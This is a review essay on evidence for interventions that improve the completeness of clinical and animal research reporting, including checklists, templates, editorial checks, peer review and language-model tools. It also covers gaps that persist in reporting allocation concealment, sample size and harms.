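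The researchers scored 955 abstracts from 2006 to 2009 on nine items that fewer than half of the 2006 abstracts had reported. They had 25 monthly averages from before the policy and 20 from after it, enough to separate a jump from the background trend. They excluded the three months in between to allow for papers already in the editorial process.

At the two enforcing journals, abstracts reported 1.5 of the nine items in January 2006. The average was already rising by about 0.04 items a month, so without any policy it would have reached about 3.5 by December 2009. When the policy began, it jumped by 1.5 items, and it then rose slightly faster than before, which added about 0.4 by the end:

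3.5 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 5.4 items

The extra 0.4 could easily be chance, but the jump was statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last months would have credited the policy with a gain of 3.9 items, about twice the 1.9 estimated from the time series.

The method can mislead if something else changes at the same time. In October 2008, for example, an international committee of medical editors recommended the same items for abstracts. That should have affected all five journals, but only the two with an active policy showed a jump, which was 1.9 items larger than the change at the other three.

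The raters could not be blinded to the journal, because each journal has its own style of abstract, and only one rater scored each abstract. Both enforcing journals are large and well staffed, and Hopewell and colleagues warn that the approach may not work at journals with fewer resources.

A dental journal provides some evidence on that point, and from full papers. *Active implementation strategy of CONSORT adherence by a dental specialty journal* (Pandis, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics* began checking the reporting of trials during the editorial process in June 2011. In 20 trials the journal published from 2007 to 2009, the typical CONSORT item appeared in 40% of papers. Under the new system, 33 of the 37 items appeared in every published trial. The four exceptions, on changes to methods, changes to outcomes,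 interim analyses and stopping early, are the ones Srinivasan and colleagues dropped from their audit because many trials have nothing to report under them.

This is about as complete as trial reports get, but the later group contains only seven papers, out of 42 trials submitted and 23 that the journal considered. Part of the improvement may therefore come from editors rejecting trials whose authors couldn't supply the missing details. Readers benefit either way, but the result doesn't show that the same authors would have written fuller papers.

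The journal later required authors to use subheadings that mirror CONSORT. *The use of tailored subheadings was successful* compared 49 submitted trials that used them with 22 that did not, and most items appeared more often in the trials with the subheadings. The study scored first submissions, before editors could ask for changes, which suggests that the format itself can help authors. But authors who ignored the requirement may also have been less careful about everything else.

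### Nature's checklist for life-science papers

The largest controlled study of a compulsory checklist concerns *Nature* and its sister journals. From 1 May 2013, researchers revising life-science papers for these journals had to complete a checklist and state where the paper covered each point. According to *Two Years Later*, the publisher introduced the checklist after claims that several of its papers contained findings other researchers could not reproduce. It also removed length limits on methods sections, so any improvement may be partly due to the extra space.

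*Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) handled several of the problems described above. The researchers sorted the Nature papers by submission date, which solved the problem of papers already in press. They matched each one with a paper on a similar topic in another publisher's journal. Then they removed dates, authors and journal names and gave each paper to two trained raters.

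The main outcome covered animal experiments. A paper passed if it addressed randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals, all four. Raters accepted a statement that the researchers had not taken a measure such as blinding, because the checklist concerns reporting.

| Share of papers with animal experiments | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
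|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the method of randomisation | 2% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Reported blinding | 4% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 2% | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Reported exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| No blinding reported, but addressed it | 2% | 55% | 1% | 1% |
| No sample size calculation reported, but mentioned it | 2% | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| Addressed all four points | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

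(The rows on papers that reported no blinding or no calculation give shares of those papers only.)

Reporting in the other journals barely changed, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. About 70% of the Nature papers had a senior author in the United States, compared with 41% of the others. This difference could affect how complete the papers were to begin with, but it doesn't easily explain why only one group improved.

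Much of the gain came from authors reporting that they had not done something. After the checklist, 63% of the Nature papers addressed blinding in some way, but only 23% reported having done it. Reporting that blinding was not done still makes a paper more complete, because "the investigators were not blinded" is much more useful to a reader judging the risk of bias than no mention of blinding.

The result was still far below the 80% target that the researchers and the publisher had set. The main obstacle was reporting excluded animals. Only 31% of papers did so, which meant that at most 31% could pass all four tests. For experiments without live animals, the share passing rose only from 0% to 3%, which was not significant.

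Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler comparison. For each of 2013 and 2015, they scored 20 animal studies from *Nature* and 20 from *Cell*, which had no compulsory checklist. Reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in *Nature*. With only 20 papers in each group, the exact ratio is unreliable. Both studies also evaluated the same policy, so they don't show that it would work for other publishers.

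The Nature checklist was compulsory, yet 37% of the animal papers published under it did not address blinding. The Edinburgh researchers could not see the completed checklists, so they couldn't tell whether authors had left the blinding question blank, pointed to a passage that did not answer it, or answered it on the form but not in the paper. In each case, the editors still published the paper. *Radiology*'s editors likewise published papers with missing sample-size explanations after its own checklist became compulsory.

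## Randomised experiments on authors, reviewers and editors

Comparing journals can't fully separate the effect of a policy from the effect of the kind of journal that adopts it, but a randomised experiment can. If a journal asks a randomly chosen half of its authors to submit a reporting checklist, both halves face the same editors, word limits and deadlines, and careful authors are about equally common in each. If the two groups' papers then differ in completeness by more than chance would explain, the request must have caused the difference.

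Researchers randomise ways of getting a guideline used, such as a writing template, an email asking for a checklist, or a reviewer who looks for missing items. No experiment can show what CONSORT itself has done since 1996, because researchers can't withhold it from a control group. Those authors could read the guidelines too, and many were writing for journals that already told them to. If both groups' papers end up equally complete, the extra step added nothing to what authors already did, but the guideline may still have influenced both groups.

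### While authors are writing

Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, tested a writing aid called COBWEB on 41 master's and doctoral students of public health in Paris. Each student got the protocol of a different real trial from the *New England Journal of Medicine* or the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, and had four hours to write its methods section in six parts: trial design, randomisation, blinding, participants, treatments and outcomes. For three parts, which a computer picked at random, COBWEB showed the student the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the details to give and an example of good reporting. For the other three, the student got only an empty text box. Because every student wrote with and without this help, differences in skill between students largely cancelled out.

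The researchers had listed in advance the details each text should contain, such as "blocks of 4" for a trial that randomised patients in blocks of four. Two raters who did not know which parts came from the tool looked for these details and scored each part from 0 to 10. The mean score was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7).

The gain was largest for trial design (5.4 points) and randomisation (3.8), and about two points for participants and treatments. It was 0.7 for blinding (−0.7 to 2.0), and students scored slightly lower with the tool on outcomes (−0.3, −2.0 to 1.3). Barnes and colleagues point out that students already scored above 6 on blinding and outcomes without help, which left less room to improve. Some room remained, though, since scores with the tool were 6.9 for blinding and 6.1 for outcomes, compared with 8.1 for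 trial design.

The students worked under easier conditions than real authors do. They had a protocol in front of them, two researchers supervising and no co-authors to consult, and they got full credit for saying that the protocol lacked a detail. The tool's prompts and the raters' keywords both followed CONSORT, so a student who worked through the prompts was bound to score well. The trial therefore shows that prompts help people transfer information they already have into a paper.

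Published papers have this problem too. The same raters scored the published methods sections of the 41 trials, including any appendices. On the parts that students had written with the tool, the published versions scored 5.4 and the students' versions scored 7.1. The raters knew which texts were published, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the protocols evidently contained many details that the published papers left out.

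Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) ran a trial called GRReaT to see whether prompts help outside a classroom, and reported it in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*. They recruited researchers who were starting to write up a health study and sent half a Word template with the items of the right guideline built into the usual headings, along with links to explanations and examples. The other half got a document that named the right guideline and gave general advice, like a journal's instructions. Participants had to send in the finished manuscript before submitting it to a journal, and in return got a free report on what was missing.

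The team randomised 130 authors, 65 to each group, and received 37 usable manuscripts, 18 from authors with the template and 19 from the others. Two raters scored the title, methods and results. On average, authors with the template reported 57% of the applicable items completely and the others 50%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4).

This interval makes it unlikely that the template raised completeness by 20 points or more, or lowered it by more than 5. It is compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of 10 or 15 points, which would be larger than most of the changes that journals have achieved in decades. With scores this variable, a trial would need about 100 finished manuscripts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points. The result is best read as inconclusive, and the paper's title fairly describes it as "no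 reliable evidence".

Counting partly reported items as complete gives 75% with the template and 71% without, a difference of 3.6 points. The paper's confidence interval for this difference, −0.127 to 0.055, can't be right because its midpoint is −0.036. The signs are almost certainly reversed, and the interval should run from −5.5 to 12.7 points.

The dropouts also weakened the protection that random assignment gives against imbalances between the groups. Each group started with 65 authors, but 93 of the 130 never contributed a usable manuscript. Among the 37 who did, eight of the 19 without the template had published more than ten papers, compared with two of the 18 who had it. If experienced authors write more complete papers, this difference would have hidden part of any benefit from the template.

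GRReaT also gave participants a report on missing items. Of the 19 authors who answered a later survey, 18 had received theirs before submitting to a journal, and all 18 said they had then changed the manuscript. Respondents were half of the participants who finished, and nobody compared the manuscripts before and after. Every participant got a report, so the trial can't show what effect the reports had.

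### At submission

The largest trial tested the common journal practice of asking for a completed checklist with the manuscript. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. Authors in one group got an email saying they had to complete a checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for animal research, and give the page for each item before their manuscript could advance. If the checklist did not arrive, staff asked once more, then let the manuscript through. They never compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the experiment.

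Two trained volunteers scored each accepted paper without knowing which group it was in. The abstract gives 762 accepted papers, but the results give 672, which matches the sum of the two groups (340 without the request and 332 with it).

The main outcome was the share of papers that met all 38 parts of the ARRIVE checklist, but no paper in either group did, so it showed no difference between them. The typical paper reported 36.8% of the applicable parts without the request and 39.5% with it. The share of papers reporting how the animals were kept, such as light cycle, temperature and food, rose from 52% to 74%. This was the only statistically significant improvement after Hair and colleagues corrected for testing 38 parts. That part of the checklist lists the specific details to report, and researchers can usually supply them after the experiment is over.

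Hair and colleagues conclude that the request had little or no impact, but their results fit a small general gain better than none. With the request, the share of papers reporting a part was higher for 29 of the 38 parts, lower for six and the same for three, and the average difference was about 2.5 percentage points. The parts aren't 38 independent tests, though, because the same papers supply all the figures. In an extra analysis, the share of papers saying whether the animals had been randomly assigned rose from 29% to 42%, while the share reporting blinded assessment of the results stayed at 19%. The request also lengthened the typical manuscript's time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

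Reporting improved much more after the *Nature* journals introduced a compulsory checklist, perhaps because authors completed it during revision, when they were closer to acceptance, and had more room to describe their methods. At *PLOS ONE*, authors could satisfy the emailed request by entering any page numbers.

### At revision

Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a website that automatically combines the CONSORT extensions a trial needs into one checklist. A trial may need several extensions, for example when it tests surgery and randomises whole clinics. Editors at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist sent authors to the site when asking for revisions. The site randomly gave authors either the combined checklist and a tool for drawing the flow diagram, or only the flow diagram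 tool.

Authors registered 324 manuscripts, but the team could analyse only 197. Most of the others were not reports of randomised trials, although the editors had instructions to include only those. In about a fifth of the manuscripts that qualified, authors had chosen the wrong extensions or missed one they needed. Pairs of raters then scored the revised manuscripts on the ten CONSORT items that experts considered most important and most often missing, plus five for each extension. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of these items and the other authors 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10).

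The interval is narrower than the full sample would have given under Hopewell and colleagues' assumptions, because the scores varied only half as much as they had assumed. They nevertheless write that losing so many manuscripts made the result less precise than planned. They designed the trial to detect a gain of 15 points, and the interval excludes a gain that large, so WebCONSORT is much better evidence of a small effect than GRReaT is. The result applies to a checklist that came without explanations or examples, after authors had finished a full draft. The team could not find out whether authors had sent the completed form to the journal.

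Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested the effect of having someone check a manuscript against the CONSORT checklist and tell its authors what is missing. The trial took place at *BMJ Open*, which already required a completed checklist for randomised trials, and included only manuscripts that had one. It therefore compared a completed checklist plus this check with a completed checklist alone.

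David Blanco, a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, checked manuscripts for eight items that matter for judging the risk of bias, including allocation concealment, blinding and loss of participants. For each gap he wrote a request, with an example of good reporting. In one, he asked the authors to say who was blinded and not just call the trial double-blind. The editor sent the requests to the authors with the reviewers' comments. Two senior researchers who did not know which authors had received requests then scored the revised manuscripts.

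Before peer review, the 24 manuscripts properly reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items, even though all had been submitted with a completed checklist. After revision, the mean was 7.0 in the group with requests and 5.7 in the other group. After adjustment for the starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), or 18 percentage points.

The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group before revision, so the team had to assign them final scores. They used eight minus the starting score, which treats the rejection of a badly reported paper as a success. This choice is debatable, but excluding the six manuscripts gives a larger difference, 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). The gain disappears only under the worst-case assumption that the three rejected manuscripts with requests would not have improved and the three without would have reached a perfect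 score. Neither outcome is likely, because eight of the nine revised manuscripts with requests improved, while none of the nine without them improved to a perfect score.

Checking the eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, and well-reported manuscripts took about as long as poorly reported ones. A journal that sends 200 trials a year to reviewers would need about 290 hours a year for these checks. Such checks are hard for specialists too. In GRReaT, the two expert raters needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript just to settle their disagreements.

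### During peer review

Reviewers already read manuscripts closely, so several teams have tried to get them to use reporting guidelines. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomised 129 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. For half of the manuscripts, the usual clinical reviewers received a standard letter that enclosed one reporting guideline and suggested others, such as CONSORT and STARD. Independently, half of the manuscripts went to an additional reviewer with expertise in statistics. Two raters who did not know the group assignments scored each manuscript before and after review on 36 features, for a total between 36 and 180.

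The letter increased the improvement in the total by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), and the statistical reviewer increased it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7). The journal did not ask the clinical reviewers whether they had opened the guidelines. The scale also covers style, organisation and how well the conclusions fit the data, so it only partly measures completeness. The 5.5-point gain is modest, slightly more than moving one feature in the list from the worst mark to the best. Still, it shows that adding a statistical reviewer can change manuscripts when a suggestion to the other reviewers doesn't.

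In a later trial at the same journal, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues combined the two ideas by testing an additional review based on guidelines such as CONSORT and STROBE (*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, 2011). EASE's *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011) summarises the result as a moderate improvement, and adds that authors found it hard to meet high standards so late in their research. Blanco and colleagues describe the effect as positive but smaller than the investigators had hoped.

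A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the two *Medicina Clínica* trials and concluded that checklists for reviewers had no effect. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61) across 152 manuscripts. The pooled figure is hard to interpret because the trials tested different interventions. In the 2007 trial, reviewers got a letter suggesting a checklist, which they could ignore, and this did almost nothing. In the 2011 trial, someone carried out a review specifically to apply a checklist, and this helped a little.

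Reminding reviewers takes less effort than recruiting extra ones. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested reminders in two parallel randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. According to the protocol for the CONSORT trial, *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, one group of reviewers would get a short explanation of the ten most important and poorly reported items and a request to check them. The researchers planned to score at least 83 published articles in each group, which makes the trial more relevant to readers than trials that assessed only revised manuscripts. The reminders did not change how many manuscripts the journals accepted. Struthers and colleagues cite the study, along with WebCONSORT and the *PLOS ONE* trial, as evidence that simply asking people to use a guideline is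 ineffective.

Reviewers may do better with training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes COBPeer, an online tool that asks reviewers a yes-or-no question about each detail in eight areas of CONSORT, then asks whether the trial's main outcome matches its registration. After an online course, junior researchers using the tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers. The study was not randomised, and it did not measure whether authors then filled the gaps. In a survey that Blanco and colleagues cite, editors also worried that reviewers who check reporting would comment less on whether the research matters.

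### Language models that write and check

If checking takes a specialist an hour and a half, software that does most of the checking could make it practical. Recent tests of language models have examined the text the models produce, but not what authors later publish.

Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, gave GPT-4o the full text of 651 published surgical trials and had it write new abstracts using only information in the paper. The original abstracts scored 9.1 out of 25 on a scale derived from CONSORT. The new ones scored 16.5 with a limit of 250 words and 17.1 with a limit of 300. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the 250-word versions were on average 43 words shorter than the originals.

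Each paper served as its own comparison, so differences between trials can't explain the result. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the researchers checked its scores against those of two experts on only 20 abstracts. Agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.86. A model may also give higher scores to text it wrote itself. Even after rewriting, abstracts got only 29% of the available marks for blinding, up from 11%, probably because many of the full papers don't explain it either.

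We can learn more about how authors would use such a tool from an earlier experiment that Abiola and colleagues cite. GPT-4 edited researchers' own conference abstracts, and raters preferred the originals to the edited versions but gave the highest marks to versions the researchers finished after choosing which of the model's edits to keep.

Other tools fill in the checklist. *RAPID*, a 2025 preprint, describes a system that reads a trial report, marks each of the 37 CONSORT sub-items as reported or not and finds the relevant passage. Its marks were correct 92% of the time for ordinary trials and 84% for trials of AI tools, which have extra items. The preprint suggests that the system could save authors time at submission. There is little reason to expect this to improve papers, since authors in the *PLOS ONE* trial completed the form and changed almost nothing. A model might help more if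 it told authors which items were missing, as Blanco did. It would need to be good at finding omissions, which was the weak point of the 16 models that He and colleagues tested. RAPID's 92% combines reported and missing items, so it doesn't show how many omissions the system caught.

Licences are a practical obstacle for any tool of this kind. Struthers and colleagues report that about half of published guidelines have licences that let people read the text but not reuse it, so they had to leave several guidelines out of their templates.

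### Checklists against specific requests

One explanation of these results is that specific requests from someone who has read the manuscript improve completeness, and checklists alone do not. The table lists the trials by stage and gives effects in percentage points of completeness, except for the 2007 trial by Cobo and colleagues, which used the 36-to-180 scale.

| Trial | Stage | What one group got | Manuscripts analysed | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
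|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Writing (exercise) | Prompts and examples for each part | 41 | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Writing | Template with guideline items | 37 | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Hair and colleagues | Submission | Request for a completed checklist | 672 | About 3, no interval given |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Revision | Customised checklist | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
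| Blanco and colleagues | Revision | Specific requests from a checker | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | Peer review | Letter suggesting guidelines to reviewers | 115 | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | Peer review | Additional statistical reviewer | 115 | 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | Peer review | Additional review against guidelines | About 90 | Moderate improvement, according to EASE |
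| Speich and colleagues | Peer review | Reminder of ten CONSORT items | At least 166 planned | Ineffective, according to Struthers and colleagues |

The evidence on checklists alone is fairly strong because it comes from large trials in working journals. It suggests gains of a few points at most. Checklists did have some effect, since the *PLOS ONE* authors added details about how they kept their animals.

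There is less evidence on specific requests. The clearest result comes from 24 manuscripts at one journal, and its confidence interval is wide. The gain was about 14 points larger than in WebCONSORT, but by a rough calculation the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1 to 29 points. The raters also scored only the eight items that Blanco had asked about. If the requests changed nothing else in the papers, the gain over all 37 parts of CONSORT would be only about 4 points. A journal may be content with that, since the eight items are central to judging bias, but it should expect improvement mainly in the items its checker asks about.

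Erik Cobo was an investigator on all three trials in which an expert reader helped, and one of the two raters in the 2007 and 2020 trials. He did not know which group a manuscript belonged to, so his involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, but no other team has repeated them yet. The best independent support is non-randomised evidence from the two general medical journals whose editors emailed authors about their abstracts, and from the orthodontics journal that checked trials against CONSORT.

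COBWEB fits the explanation least well, because it produced the largest gain in the table without a checker. Its prompts did resemble specific requests, since they broke each item into the details needed for the particular kind of trial. The gain could have come from that specificity, from showing the prompts before the students had written anything, or from the supervised session. GRReaT also prompted authors early but did not supervise them, and too few finished to show which feature mattered.

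A journal could answer much of this by randomising manuscripts to three groups: no checklist, a checklist, and a checklist followed by specific requests. Raters would then score the published papers on every item in the guideline, so they would also catch any neglect of the items nobody had asked about.

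## Items that stay missing: harms, allocation concealment and sample size

Average completeness can rise for decades while a few items stay missing from many papers. Of the 21,041 trial reports that Srinivasan and colleagues audited, 95.9% gave the scientific background and 89.2% stated the objectives, but only 16.1% described how the researchers concealed the allocation. These rates pool papers from 1966 to 2024, so recent papers probably do better. But in *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions*, human raters found a similar gap in 75 trials of nutrition for mild cognitive impairment, where 94.7% said which patients were eligible and 33.3% described allocation concealment. Many papers also leave out the assumptions behind the sample size or how the researchers looked for harms.

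### How recruiters can steer patients

In a trial with a central telephone service, the recruiter phones in the patient's details and learns the treatment only after the service has registered the patient. A recruiter who dislikes the treatment can't undo the registration. In a trial with sealed envelopes, the recruiter is supposed to open the next numbered envelope once the patient has agreed to take part, but a determined recruiter could easily open it the night before and enrol a patient who suits the treatment inside. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson, in *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials*, cite a surgical trial in which three of the five surgeons had opened envelopes to get round the randomisation.

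Recruiters who steer patients into a particular group can make a useless treatment look good. Suppose half of all patients are frail, and 40% of frail patients die, compared with 10% of fit ones. With fair allocation, about 25% of each group dies. If recruiters steer patients so that 60% of the new-treatment group is fit but only 40% of the control group is, the death rates are 22% and 28%. A treatment that does nothing then appears to prevent about a fifth of deaths.

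A central service doesn't remove the problem if it allocates patients in small blocks. In a block of four, two patients get each treatment, so if the first two patients at a hospital both get the new drug, the next two must get the control. A recruiter who knows the block size and can see what earlier patients received can always work out the last allocation in a block, and the third in one block out of three.

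People have predicted upcoming allocations in real trials. In a trial of extra oxygen for premature babies with an eye disease, recruitment slowed at some centres after certain allocations because clinicians who expected the next baby to go to the control group held babies back. A trial of rehabilitation after hip fracture used telephone randomisation but still failed because someone deciphered its blocks of six.

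To judge the risk of selection bias, a reader needs to know how the researchers hid the next allocation, who had access to it and, if staff could see the treatments, how large the blocks were. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson quote a 2015 multiple myeloma trial that reported only that researchers had randomly assigned patients in a 1:1 ratio.

### How often papers describe concealment

Audits give very different figures for allocation concealment. Kilicoglu and colleagues used software to look for an explicit statement and found one in 5.1% of papers from 1966 to 1990 and 19.3% of those from 2010 to 2018. Dechartres and colleagues used Cochrane reviewers' judgements of whether they knew enough about a trial to assess its risk of bias. The reviewers lacked the information for 70.1% of trials from 1986 to 1990 and 44.6% of those from 2011 to 2014, so they could judge 55.4% of the later group.

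Other teams asked much the same question as the Cochrane reviewers. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* covers 989 trials, also from Cochrane reviews, and *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* covers 4,715 trials from five decades. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring engagement with authors of randomised controlled trials to develop recommendations*, rated 95 trials published in core clinical journals in one month of 2019. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson rated 79 trials published in the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the summer of 2015.

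| Audit | Trials | What counted as reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 21,041 from 1966–2024 | Language model judged the item met | 16% |
| Kilicoglu and colleagues | Those from 2010–2018 | Classifier found a sentence on it | 19% |
| *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* | 75 | Raters found a description | 33% |
| *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* | 4,715 | Raters could judge the risk | 37% |
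| *The effect of the CONSORT statement* | 989 | Cochrane reviewers could judge the risk | 39% |
| Dechartres and colleagues | Those from 2011–2014 | Cochrane reviewers could judge the risk | 55% |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 trials | 95 | Raters could judge the risk | 57% |
| Clark and colleagues, 2015 trials | 79 in four leading journals | Raters could judge the risk | 78% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counted. A human rater can infer concealment from other facts, while a classifier that looks for a sentence on concealment does not. In a double-blind trial with placebo, the recruiter hands over the next numbered pack and all the packs look alike, so both teams led by Clark counted such trials as adequate whether or not the paper mentioned concealment. In the 2019 sample, 20 of the 54 adequate trials were counted this way. If none of the 20 had an explicit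 statement, the share would fall from 57% to 36%, close to the 33% for the nutrition trials.

The software also made mistakes, but they explain less. The correction for missed items described earlier raises the 16.1% from Srinivasan and colleagues only to about 20%. That correction assumes the model did as well on concealment as on the average item, which nobody has shown. The team also divided by all 21,041 papers for every item, so it may have counted some discarded medium-confidence judgements as omissions.

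The Cochrane figure is also uncertain. Dechartres and colleagues compared the ratings that different reviews gave the same trial, for 1,065 trials. The ratings for allocation concealment matched in only 75% of trials, and most disagreements were over whether the risk was low or unclear. The figure may also be too high because reviewers left out some badly run trials or, as Catillon warned, got details from outside the paper.

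By the best estimate, about a fifth of papers in the 2010s explicitly described allocation concealment in a way software could detect, and about half gave a trained reader enough information to judge it. Even the leading journals are not improving much. *Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2005) found that concealment was unclear in 26% of 234 trials in the same four journals in 2002. In 2015 it was unclear in 22% of 79 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

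Papers that mention allocation concealment often omit important details. Of the 95 trials from 2019, 17 used envelopes. Nine of those 17 papers described how the envelopes were secured, six stated who opened them and five stated who prepared them. Only three included all the information a reader needs.

### A sample size needs its assumptions

Researchers are supposed to decide how many patients to recruit before a trial begins. When the outcome is an event such as a heart attack, a standard formula for two equal groups is:

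Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* is the share of control patients whom the researchers expect to have the event, and *p₂* is the share they hope for with the new treatment. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

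For a fall from 20% to 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1275, or 0.2875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The required sample size is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 902 patients per group. Doubling the hoped-for difference cuts the number of patients needed by more than three-quarters.

| Control group | New treatment | Power | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 80% | 902 |
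| 20% | 10% | 80% | 196 |
| 20% | 15% | 90% | 1,208 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 80% | 902 |

The top and bottom rows show why the sample size means little by itself. A paper that says only "we needed 902 patients per group" could describe a trial in which the researchers expected to prevent a quarter of events in a high-risk population, or half of events in a low-risk one. Unless the paper states these assumptions, readers can't object to unrealistic ones or repeat the calculation to find a mistake.

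*Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials* (Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, 2009) examined 215 trials published in six leading general journals in 2005 and 2006. Ten papers (5%) had no sample size calculation, and another 92 (43%) left out at least one input. Of the papers that gave a calculation, a fifth left out the expected result in the control group, and only half of the rest gave its source.

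Charles and colleagues repeated the calculation for 157 trials from some of the world's most selective journals, assuming the usual 5% two-sided test if the paper had left out only that. For 47 of them (30%), the published target sample size differed from the recalculated one by more than 10%. The target was too high in 28 and too low in 19, and peer reviewers had apparently not repeated the calculation.

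The assumptions were often wrong too. In 45 of the 145 trials that could be compared (31%), the control group's result differed from the assumed value by more than 30%. Such an error can reduce a trial's power. Suppose researchers recruit 902 patients per group to detect a fall from 20% to 15%, but only 14% of control patients have the event. If the treatment still prevents a quarter of events, the trial's power is about 62% instead of 80%. Readers would want to know this when a trial finds "no significant difference". Only 73 of the 215 papers (34%) had all the necessary inputs, an accurate calculation and a control-group assumption within 30% of the result.

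Outside the leading journals, reporting is worse. *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials* summarises a later review by Lee and Tse, which found a sample size calculation in 51.8% of papers and all the necessary elements in only 40%. It also cites two narrower sets of papers. Of 97 publications from 2004 to 2014 on age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, 18% described a calculation, and in a study of COVID-19 trials, one paper in four gave a complete one. In *The quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials of electroacupuncture for stroke*, all 70 papers described the eligible patients and the treatment in full, but only four explained the sample size.

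### What the harms extension asks for

Harms are the unwanted medical events that patients experience during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. One of the 22 items in the 2001 version of CONSORT covered harms, and the rest mainly concerned intended effects. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* explains that the CONSORT Group published an extension for harms in 2004 because evidence had built up that trial reports covered them badly.

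The 2022 update adds harms to the main CONSORT checklist. The item on trial objectives now covers both benefits and harms. Authors should define each harm they planned to measure and say how and when they assessed it. If they also report harms they had not planned to measure, they should explain how they identified those harms and chose which to report. They should also say whether the people assessing harms knew who had received which treatment.

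The way a trial assesses harms can change the reported rate several-fold. Suppose 30 of 100 patients on a drug get headaches. A nurse who asks every patient about headaches at every visit may record nearly all 30, while a team that waits for patients to complain may record ten. Two trials of the same drug could publish rates of about 30% and 10%, and a reader who doesn't know how each trial collected its data would think that one group had tolerated the drug better. A paper that lists only harms above some threshold, such as 5% of patients, can also leave out a rare but serious event.

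Few audits scored the same kinds of paper before and after CONSORT's harms extension. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* offers a related comparison, from before and after CONSORT's 2008 extension for abstracts. It found that 57.3% of abstracts from 2005 to 2007 mentioned harms, compared with 65.2% from 2014 to 2016. The increase was not statistically significant, although nine of the 15 items scored did improve significantly. About 98% of abstracts included conclusions in both periods. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, an audit of 177 stroke trials, also found that reporting of many items improved over time but reporting of harms did not.

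Audits against the 2022 list show which items are missing. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. All of them gave the scientific background, but only 19% stated objectives for both benefits and harms, and 24% fully defined their outcomes for both. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* examined eight trials, which reported between 21% and 64% of the applicable items, with a median of 50%. Seven of the eight had an adequate abstract covering benefits and harms, but only three fully defined their outcomes and how they measured them.

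Seven of those eight MDMA trials appeared before the 2022 list existed, so their scores don't show that authors ignored it. The list is also demanding, because a paper that states clear objectives only for benefits gets no credit for them. Still, 18 years after the first extension, Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues wrote in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (2022) that information on harms remained absent or inconsistent in clinical trials.

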